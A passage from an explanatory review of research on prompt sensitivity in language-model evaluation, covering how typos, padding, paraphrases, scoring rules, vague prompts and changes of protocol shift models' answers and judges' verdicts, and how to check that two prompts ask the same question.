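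The test is fair only if the altered questions have the same answers as the originals. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes (typos, missing small words, split words and merged words). It classified 99.8% as keeping the crucial information. The few failures came from damage to important words, such as a split in the phrase "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a loss, the experts must have reported one in roughly 6% of cases, so 99.8% is probably a little too high.

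A question can also keep all its information and still become much harder to read. By default, the typo generator altered each word and each character with a probability of 0.5, which is far worse than most people's typing. For *perturber*, an IBM software tool that makes similar edits, Tran (2026) used a Llama model to judge whether the original and edited texts meant the same. The model rated all of the padding and formatting edits as equivalent, but only 74% of the word-level ones. This does not contradict the 99.8% for Brittlebench, because the edits, the judge and the question put to the judge all differed. It does suggest that "keeps the crucial information" is an easier test to pass than "means the same".

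### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model's answers can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the same question gets different answers under different prompts. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $D$ be the item, and let $P$ be the version of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

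The item part is large when the model gets some items right under every version and others wrong under every version. The prompt part is the variance across versions within each item, averaged over items. If the model answers item $i$ correctly under a share $a_i$ of the versions, that item's variance is $a_i(1-a_i)$, which is zero if the answer is always right or always wrong.

The brittleness score is the prompt part as a share of the total. For a model $m$, with prompt part $P_{mb}$ and total variance $V_{mb}$ on benchmark $b$, it is

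$$\Pi_m=\frac{\sum_b P_{mb}}{\sum_b V_{mb}}$$

The earlier example of five items labelled harmful or safe under four templates shows how this works. Suppose that item 4, whose labels split evenly, is harmful, and that the majority label is correct for the other four items. For items 1 to 5 in order, the judge is then right under 100%, 100%, 75%, 50% and 75% of the templates. Its accuracy is 80% and its total variance is 0.16, of which 0.125 is the prompt part. The brittleness score is 0.78.

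If item 1 is actually safe, the judge gets it wrong every time. The judge's labels are unchanged and the prompt part is still 0.125, but the total variance rises to 0.24 and the brittleness score falls to 0.52. A model can therefore look less brittle because it gets more items wrong under every prompt. The prompt part alone avoids this problem. With $m$ versions of the prompt, it equals PromptSensiScore multiplied by $(m-1)/2m$, so it carries the same information as that older measure.

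Romanou and colleagues found brittleness scores of roughly one half for most of the open models and above about one quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, but stable differences between questions dominated on the other four multiple-choice tests.

These scores are upper limits on the effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the variance attributed to the prompt includes any variation that would have occurred between runs of an identical prompt. They acknowledge this, and also that harsher changes would automatically raise the scores. The "half the variance" result therefore applies to this particular mixture of typos, padding and paraphrases and is not a fixed property of the models.

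### Which changes did the damage

The next table gives the largest fall in accuracy within each kind of change, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
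| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The headline fall of about 21 percentage points is for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the text. Its accuracy dropped from 43.5% to 21.9%, so it lost about half its correct answers. No other model in the table lost as much accuracy from padding, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better with extra spaces or line breaks than without them.

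The effect of quotation marks also seems to depend on how the evaluator obtains the answers. The appendix to *Brittlebench* includes another set of scores for the same open models and benchmarks, in which quotation marks lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 2.6 points. In that set, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the unaltered questions is 55%, not 82%. Such a large difference probably comes from how the models were asked for their answers or how those answers were scored, not from the models' knowledge.

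Paraphrases did little harm to most models, and they raised the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models by about two or three points. These results are the most relevant ones for choosing between well-written templates, and they give the least support to the view that instability is a weakness of the model. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, in which case paraphrases written by people could do more harm.

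GPT-5 is the exception, falling 5.7 points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save money. In this mode it scored lower on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, so the figures are weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs at its best.

The small changes in accuracy under paraphrases could also be net figures, with some answers becoming wrong while others become right. Tran describes an edit that swaps commonly confused words. It barely changed the accuracy of any model tested, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

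A large drop in score does not always mean that the model misunderstood the problem. On the programming benchmark, word-level changes cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 48% to 2%. Models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed even where the logic was right. Ignoring obvious typos is a useful skill, but it is different from solving the problem.

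A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes any swap between neighbours, even if the two models had almost the same accuracy. One such swap leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. With no worked examples in the prompt, most changes reordered the models only slightly, with average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, but padding with quotation marks or line breaks could disrupt the order badly, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63 respectively.

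### Why the same meaning can produce different answers

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look for the cause inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers use to compute the probabilities of the next token. If the hidden state depended only on meaning, two prompts with the same meaning would produce the same state and the same answer.

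Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two such prompts, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability of the correct answer $y$. For states that are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give an approximate limit on how far the log probability can move:

$$\left|\ln\pi(y\mid h_1)-\ln\pi(y\mid h_0)\right|\;\lesssim\;\left\|\nabla_h\ln\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

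The first factor measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves, and the second is the distance between the two states. If either were close to zero, rewording the prompt could hardly affect the answer.

Liu and Chu calculated both factors for eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this, so the limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, which at first moves pictures of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models scatter prompts that ought to form a cluster.

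The contrast is less clear than it sounds. For the image classifier, they scaled every list of numbers to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They cannot have done this for the language models, where there are distances of 70, so some of the growth may only reflect numbers getting larger from layer to layer. A distance of 70 is also large for an approximation meant for small distances. The distance between paraphrases alone cannot show whether prompts cluster, because that depends on whether prompts with the same meaning are closer to each other than to prompts with different meanings.

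They also tested the explanation by intervening in the models. When they forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity consistently fell. This confirms that the differences in hidden states contribute to the differences in output, as expected, because the later layers work from those states. The intervention doesn't show why training leaves those differences.

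Liu and Chu's comparison of different edits fits the Brittlebench results well. On a set of open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved them least. They attribute this to how text is split into tokens. A typo that may look minor to a human reader can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens intact.

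They also found that the limit rises with PromptSensiScore within each family of models, although each family has only two or three members, which is too few to establish much. The template usually explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This need not worry anyone using these models as judges, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a template can shift a logit a long way without affecting the verdict.

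Zhuo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that sensitivity reflects a lack of confidence. In their tests, models that gave the correct answer a higher probability were more stable across prompts. The two explanations are compatible, because rewording shifts the probabilities, and the verdict flips if the options were close enough for the shift to change their order. Uncertainty may be reasonable when a model judges a borderline comment, but uncertainty about a clear-cut question, such as whether "East" is one of three suits of cards, is still a weakness of the model.

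### Whether larger and newer models solve the problem

*ProSA* (2024) says in its summary that larger models are more robust, but its detailed results are mixed. Llama3-70B was the most stable of the eight open models that Zhuo and colleagues tested, but the next two, InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B, were among the smaller ones. Three Qwen1.5 models had similar sensitivity, although they ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Size helped more clearly when the prompt included worked examples. All the Qwen models became more stable, and the larger ones gained more as the number of examples increased.

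*Brittlebench* (2026) shows the same uneven pattern. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the average fall in accuracy halved, from 11.5 points at 8B parameters to 5.7 at 70B. It was 4.2 points for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. But Qwen3 8B did worse than Qwen3 4B, almost entirely because of quotation marks. All eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points under word-level changes, so model size made little difference there. Worked examples did not reliably help either. With them, Qwen3 8B's loss under padding rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points, contrary to the earlier finding in *ProSA*.

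In the set-membership test, using a larger model changed the type of error more than the number of errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B both answered 99.5% of cases correctly. The smaller model wrongly accepted 1.5% of words that had been removed from the set, while the larger one accepted only 0.03%. Almost all of the larger model's errors were rejections of words that were in the set. A moderator might care a great deal about this difference, since wrongly flagging a comment and missing a toxic one have different consequences.

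These studies all tested models that answer questions. *JudgeSense* compares three sizes of Qwen as judges, so it gives more direct evidence on whether larger models give more stable verdicts.

Recent models can also reason at length before answering, which might help them recover the meaning of a garbled prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to work through the questions step by step. This reduced its average loss of accuracy from typos, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. These changes to the prompt also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as scored by GPT-5, and better reasoning went with more correct answers. Reasoning may give limited protection because it starts from the same damaged text.

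## The view that scoring rules and vague prompts cause much of it

Evaluators use a scoring rule to judge whether a model is right, wrong or inconsistent, and a rule that works under one template may fail under another. The two sets of scores in *Brittlebench* differ widely on how much harm quotation marks do, which suggests how much can depend on the scoring rule. Some researchers therefore argue that evaluators have blamed models for faults in the scoring, or in prompts that didn't make clear which answers would count.

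### Checking answers by meaning

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this by scoring the same models in two ways. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three required free answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematical problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Each benchmark had twelve templates, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o.

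Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options on the multiple-choice tests and applied text-matching rules on NarrativeQA and MATH. For the alternative, the models wrote out their answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's conventional accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper's text also mentions a 17-point range for the judge's scores, but twelve values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The 0.5 in the paper's table implies a range of about two points at most.

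Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the scorer was probably checking the wrong tokens. Four of the twelve templates number the options instead of lettering them, and Hua and colleagues report that this change alone can reverse the ranking of the four open models. Another five require a set phrase, such as "The answer is", before the label, so many of the templates do more than paraphrase the prompt. A scorer that checks for a letter straight after the prompt will give low scores on such templates, regardless of the model's ability. If Gemma-2 had scored 25% on the four numbered templates and 90% on the other eight, the standard deviation would be 31 points, close to the 28 reported.

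The next table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, measured by average rank correlation. The last column gives the share of questions for which human readers judged the answers correct under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scores | Rank correlation, judge's scores | Same correctness under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
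| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

ARC-Challenge, the paper's main example, shows the largest gain. The ranking on GPQA was still unsteady with the judge. Hua and colleagues give a higher figure for GPQA, 0.90, but it includes the three commercial models, which have no conventional scores on this test. Adding much stronger models makes any ranking look steadier, since the stronger models tend to finish ahead of the smaller ones under every template.

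On NarrativeQA, the conventional score counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years". The rule-based scorer for MATH instead takes the final answer from a marked place in the text, simplifies it and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the correct one. This worked as well as the judge, which suggests that the problems elsewhere came from crude rules rather than from rule-based scoring itself. However, the MATH prompts differed by little more than headings such as "Problem" and "Task", and they all included worked examples that showed the model how to present its answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger changes of wording would do no harm.

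### How often the answers themselves changed

The figures in the last column come from three students, who each marked 3,600 answers. One model had given these answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. Its answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall. For the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though people were marking the answers. On GPQA, this happened for nearly half of the questions.

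Hua and colleagues cite the same data as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for pairs of templates. A single differing answer out of twelve breaks unanimity. Fleiss' kappa across the templates was 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA. Because each answer is marked either right or wrong, chance agreement is at least one half, so two templates picked at random can differ in correctness on at most 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA.

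Their main measures, the spread of accuracy and the ranking of models, do not show these changes when they cancel out. In the ARC-Challenge sample, 14% of the questions switched between right and wrong, although Gemma-2's accuracy on the full test hardly changed.

The main reply to Hua and colleagues is that the judge is itself sensitive, which affects the scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues read the paper as a comparison of ways to score a model, which leaves open how stable the scorer is. Hua and colleagues' own results give some reason for concern. When they rescored ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the spread across templates hardly changed for six of the seven models. But the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. If the answers were the same both times, as they should have been,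 the difference came from the judge.

Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instructions almost fixed, so their experiment can't show the effect of rewording them. They gave their judge the correct answer, while *JudgeSense* and most moderation systems require a verdict without one, which is a harder task. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* treats judging with and without the correct answer as separate methods and compares each with human grading. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that rigid matching cannot have inflated their own estimates, because more lenient matching would recover few extra verdicts from a judge that returns YES or NO.

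### Prompts that leave the answer open

A vague prompt can cause instability even if the scoring rule is sound. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The minimal prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested are clear examples. One is a film review followed by "My feedback to the film is". It does not limit the answer to "positive" or "negative", so a remark about the acting is also a valid continuation.

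Pecher and colleagues compared ten such prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. They tested both sets on SST2 (film reviews), AG News (articles to be sorted into four topics) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test). They used three LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

For the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on SST2, accuracy from generated text rose from 14% with minimal prompts to 91% with instructions, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 15 points to 1. As with the base version, most outputs under the minimal prompts must have lacked a valid label, which counted as an error. Reading the label from token probabilities gave 85% accuracy with the same minimal prompts. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to output a label, rather than from classifying the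 reviews more accurately.

Instructions could also make the scores from token probabilities more consistent. On MMLU, they raised the same model's accuracy from 51% to 69% and cut the standard deviation from 21 points to less than 1. Worked examples had a similar effect without any instruction. On SST2, adding two examples per class to the minimal prompts raised accuracy measured by token probabilities from 85% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 0.4.

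AG News is the main exception. When answers were read from token probabilities, the base models did worse with instructions than without them, and LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%. The instruction-trained LLaMA-2 improved from 62% to 70%. Accuracy from generated text rose, from 9% to 68% for the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1, but the standard deviation was still 5 points. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models. Naming the labels did not reliably make the verdicts on this dataset accurate or stable.

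### When tiny probabilities decide the label

The labels also had very little probability under the minimal prompts. In the base LLaMA-3.1 on SST2, the combined probability of "negative" and "positive" averaged 2.5%, compared with 53% under the instructions. On AG News, the four topics together had about 0.05%. The final scores do not show this, because the scorer returns a label however low the labels' probabilities are.

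Some scorers also rescale the probabilities of the options so that they add up to one. If $p(o)$ is the probability of the first token of option $o$, and the options begin with different tokens, then

$$\mu=\sum_{o}p(o),\qquad \tilde p(o)=\frac{p(o)}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the total probability of the options and $\tilde p(o)$ is the rescaled value. In the earlier example, where YES had a probability of 0.03 and NO had 0.02, $\mu$ is 0.05 and the rescaled probability of YES is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the two probabilities were a million times smaller.

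*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers together about five in a trillion, but the scorer still returned a forecast from those numbers. When allowed to write freely, the model answered the quoted question before giving its forecast.

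Guo and colleagues measured those forecasts by the AUC, the probability that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than one where the reader was wrong. The AUC averaged 0.49 across three Qwen3 models, about the 0.5 expected by chance. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", numbers became the likely next tokens and the AUC rose to 0.62. Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped these models from starting their replies with a letter.

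Judges can have the same problem when the item they are judging contains its own instructions. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation toolkit, quote a question with lettered options and then take the first A or B in the judge's output as its verdict. The count includes every configuration exposed to the problem, whether or not it gives wrong verdicts.

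Verdicts can be much better than chance even when the labels have tiny probabilities, although Pecher and colleagues infer that such verdicts are more or less random. On AG News, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, the base LLaMA-3.1 was between 66% and 75% accurate with minimal prompts that gave the labels almost no probability. Guo and colleagues report a similar case, in which a model judges whether its own answer to a trivia question is true. "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, yet comparing the two gave an average AUC of 0.86. A low $\mu$ is best treated as a warning to check the scores against known answers, and computing $\mu$ itself requires no gold labels. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, prompts that gave the labels more probability were consistently more accurate than other prompts of the same type.

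A high $\mu$ can also be misleading. In one rating task that Guo and colleagues examined, adding a space before each option raised $\mu$ from almost zero to 0.99 in Qwen3-4B. But all five ratings then began with the same token, a space, so the first token could not distinguish them.

To find out where in the model vague prompts cause problems, Pecher and colleagues trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the gold label from the hidden state at each layer. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both kinds of prompt, and only slightly worse than with worked examples. The hidden states there apparently encoded whether the review was positive, even when the prompt gave the model no reason to output that. This is consistent with Liu and Chu's finding that the hidden states of equivalent prompts differ most in the last layers.

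However, a probe learns from gold labels and may pick up information that the model would not use. Pecher and colleagues also report that the probes fell to around chance in the last layers, which they take as a sign that the failure arises there. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy under good prompts, because a model computes its output from the last layer, so the result for the middle layers is more convincing.

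### First tokens and written answers

Reading the first token can also create instability that the written answers do not have. *My Answer is C* shows this with opinion questions. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70B, compared with 32% when the prompt instructed the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

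*Look at the Text* tested the stability of first-token and written answers by adding typos, swapping words and reordering the options. The gap was largest for option order, where the entropy of Gemma-7B's choices was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written answer (lower is more stable). For Mistral-7B it was 0.52 by both methods. Mistral usually began its reply with the letter of its answer, and the two methods disagreed on only 10% of questions, compared with 57% for Gemma. Written answers were therefore more stable mainly in models whose first token often didn't match their written answer. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones.

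The two methods can also differ when a model refuses to answer. Llama2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so it scored zero on written answers there, but the first-token method still assigned it a letter for each question. Which result is better depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model might have chosen or what a user would have received.

Written answers need an extraction method, and that can fail too. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared pattern matching, token probabilities and extraction by another language model with human readers' judgement. Traditional methods tended to underestimate the models, and the language models that extracted answers missed contradictions, such as reasoning that supports one option before the reply names another. The paper also describes a trade-off between a strict format,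 which makes the answer easy to extract, and giving the model more room to reason before choosing.

The written answer is sometimes less useful than the token probabilities. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, the models' written forecasts predicted readers' success less well than the probabilities taken after the opening phrase, because the written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of 240 passages. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, takes both predictions from a single reply, so it doesn't have to choose between the methods. If a model does well by token probabilities but badly by written answer, the gap points to a formatting problem, which would look like ignorance if only the written answer were scored.

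### What better scoring and clearer prompts leave over

Faulty scoring and vague prompts probably explain many of the most dramatic results, in which accuracy drops to chance when the prompt's layout changes. Pecher and colleagues list FormatSpread, the source of the 76-point gap, among the studies that relied on minimal prompts. They add that studies with fuller instructions still find large effects, though often after larger changes to the prompt.

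The remaining instability is harder to attribute to scoring. In Hua and colleagues' human check, some answers did change from right to wrong. The templates in *JudgeSense* state the permitted answers, and a flip from YES to NO is not an extraction error.

Instructions can also specify the form of the answer but leave the question vague. A moderator who asks for YES or NO has not explained whether sarcasm about a politician counts as toxic. Yang and colleagues studied gaps of this kind with 60 requirements for three writing tasks, such as warning travellers about the weather. Models often met a requirement that the prompt left out, but how often they did so varied more than twice as much between prompts as when the prompt stated it. Performance fell by up to 19% as the number of stated requirements grew, so stating everything was not a solution. A judge that returns one label may cope better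 with a long list than a model doing these writing tasks, but a moderator who adds a clause to the policy for every borderline case could face the same difficulty.

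## The view that the prompt is part of the measurement

On the third view of instability, many changes of template also change the question to some degree. For example, a moderator who adds a clause about sarcasm to the policy makes the template clearer but also changes what counts as toxic, so some comments will get a new label. On this view, a verdict belongs to a model and a prompt together, much as a survey answer belongs to a respondent and a question. A result from a single template therefore describes one measuring instrument, and another template may give a different reading without either being wrong.

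Different models do best with different templates, so a score can't be split neatly into the model's ability and the prompt's quality. This is one reason to treat model and prompt as a pair. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on the multiple-choice test MMLU with 100 templates. Within a single subject, most models' accuracy differed by around ten points between their best and worst templates, but no set of templates was reliably best across models.

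The view is most persuasive when a question has no agreed answer, because no gold label can show which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. It is too convenient as a general defence of models, since anyone could explain away any flip in verdict by saying that the question had changed. Its proponents need a way to tell when two prompts express the same question.

### Moral dilemmas under different prompts

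For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. The models ran at a temperature of 0.4, so some verdicts would have changed between identical runs.

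Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, wrote eleven altered versions of each dilemma. Three had surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather. Two reframed the story: one told it in the first person without mentioning Reddit, and the other told it in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The other six added a persuasive claim, such as that all the narrator's friends agreed with them.

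Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the protocol, meaning the way the models had to answer. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions to the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. In the last alternative, free text, the model received only the dilemma and could reply in any form.

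The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The noise column is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the standard prompt did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Noise | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Explanation first | System message | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
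| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55 |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as within the models' own noise. They probably missed a small effect. They count a dilemma as noisy if any of three runs of the original differs, but they ran each edited version only once and compared it with the most common of the three original verdicts. If a dilemma's verdicts vary between only two labels, a fourth run of the original would differ from that majority verdict only one third to two thirds as often as the three runs differ among themselves. The noise figure to compare with 7.5% is therefore about 3% to 6%. For GPT-4.1, the share of verdicts changed by the edits exceeded even the uncorrected noise figure.

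Changes of viewpoint flipped far more verdicts, 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped after a change of viewpoint. But viewpoint was probably not the main cause. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept the viewpoint and mainly removed the forum's language, turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault" for saying it. This version still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The judges' instructions also no longer mentioned the forum, and they replaced its labels with others such as "in the wrong". A model that has learned how Reddit users judge each other could reasonably answer differently when the prompt doesn't mention Reddit.

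The persuasive additions flipped 10.8% of verdicts, and such a flip may be a sensible response to new information. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea that makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

### What the changes of protocol show

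Protocol changes are the most relevant to judges because they leave the dilemma unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested them on 1,200 texts, and the last three columns of the table cover the 100 that were unaltered. Across all 1,200, verdicts under the structured protocols agreed in 67.6% of cases (kappa 0.55), and verdicts under all three protocols matched in only 35.7%.

The 35.7% almost certainly counts free text as one of the three protocols. On the unaltered texts, the three structured protocols all gave the same verdict in 64.8% of cases. Most of the apparent drop in agreement therefore comes from free text, where a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each reply and assigned one of the five labels.

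Those labels are not very reliable. Two human annotators who labelled a sample of the replies agreed on 66% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one annotator on 48% and with the other on 56%. It chose "no verdict" for 40% of the replies, compared with 15–19% for the annotators, so it seems to have treated much hedged advice as a refusal to judge. Some of the flips in the free-text column must be labelling errors. The annotators agreed much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, with a kappa of 0.76. That makes it more credible that the models blamed narrators less often in free text than when they had to pick a label.

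Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any other factor they tested, but they tested protocol on a different mix of dilemmas. In the full collection, 56% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the hardest to flip. For the protocol test, they picked equal numbers of dilemmas for four of the verdicts, so only a quarter were of this stable kind. A sample with more borderline cases will show more flips from any cause, including noise.

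Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions in the system-message comparison as identical, but in the printed prompts the system version has shorter definitions of the labels, which may have contributed to the result. The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts under this protocol, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%.

Four models that reason before they answer, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the protocol sample. In their written reasoning, the models rechecked their conclusions mostly on the same dilemmas, which were also where verdicts varied most. This suggests that those dilemmas were hard to settle, which fits the idea that a forced choice of label hides real ambiguity.

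### When two prompts ask the same question

Two prompts pose the same question if anyone who understands both would have to give the same label to each. In practice, an evaluator can check four things:

- **Options:** the permitted labels and their definitions are the same.
- **Direction:** each label has the same meaning, so that YES is not good news in one prompt and bad news in the other.
- **Construct:** both prompts ask about the same property, and not, for example, about toxicity in one and rudeness in the other.
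- **Item text:** the text to be judged is identical.

A script can check whether two prompts have the same options and item text, and a careful reader can check the direction in a minute. It is harder to check whether they measure the same construct. One way is to look for a counterexample, a person who could answer the two prompts differently without contradicting themselves.

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had a model reword 200 opinion questions five times each, and one of the two authors checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Their sample question is whether higher education should be free for students. One rewording is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?", and another is whether governments should eliminate tuition fees. Someone who considers free university fair but unaffordable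 would say yes to the first and no to the second. "Financial burden" could also include rent. The most consistent models gave their majority answer to about 91% of the rewordings, and some of the remaining answers may have been correct responses to a different question.

The early JudgeSense template that reversed the meaning of YES fails the check on direction. It was one of five templates for factual accuracy, so four of the ten pairs included it. A judge that answered every prompt correctly would appear to agree with itself on only 60% of pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues first found that same average across nine judges.

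Bellibatlu and colleagues had tried to screen out prompt pairs that weren't equivalent by asking GPT-4o-mini to check each one. It rejected only six of the 125 pairs for this task, and removing them raised agreement to 63%. After correction for the reversed template, agreement was 100% for eight of the nine judges and 88% for the other, a Mistral model. Before the correction, Mistral had the highest agreement, at 71%, so the faulty template had lowered the scores and made the least consistent judge look like the most consistent. All these figures come from the version of the paper that they withdrew.

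In the current version, all templates for a task use the same options in the same direction, and a script verifies this. No human or model has independently checked that each pair measures the same construct, which Bellibatlu and colleagues list as a limitation.

Human checks can be unreliable too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers examine 100 of the altered dilemmas. Both said all 100 preserved the core conflict. But one noticed unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they had only one of these texts in common.

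The next table applies the four checks to several changes.

| Change | Options | Direction | Construct | Item text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this comment toxic?" becomes "Decide whether this comment is toxic" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| JudgeSense's reversed template | Same | Reversed | Same | Same |
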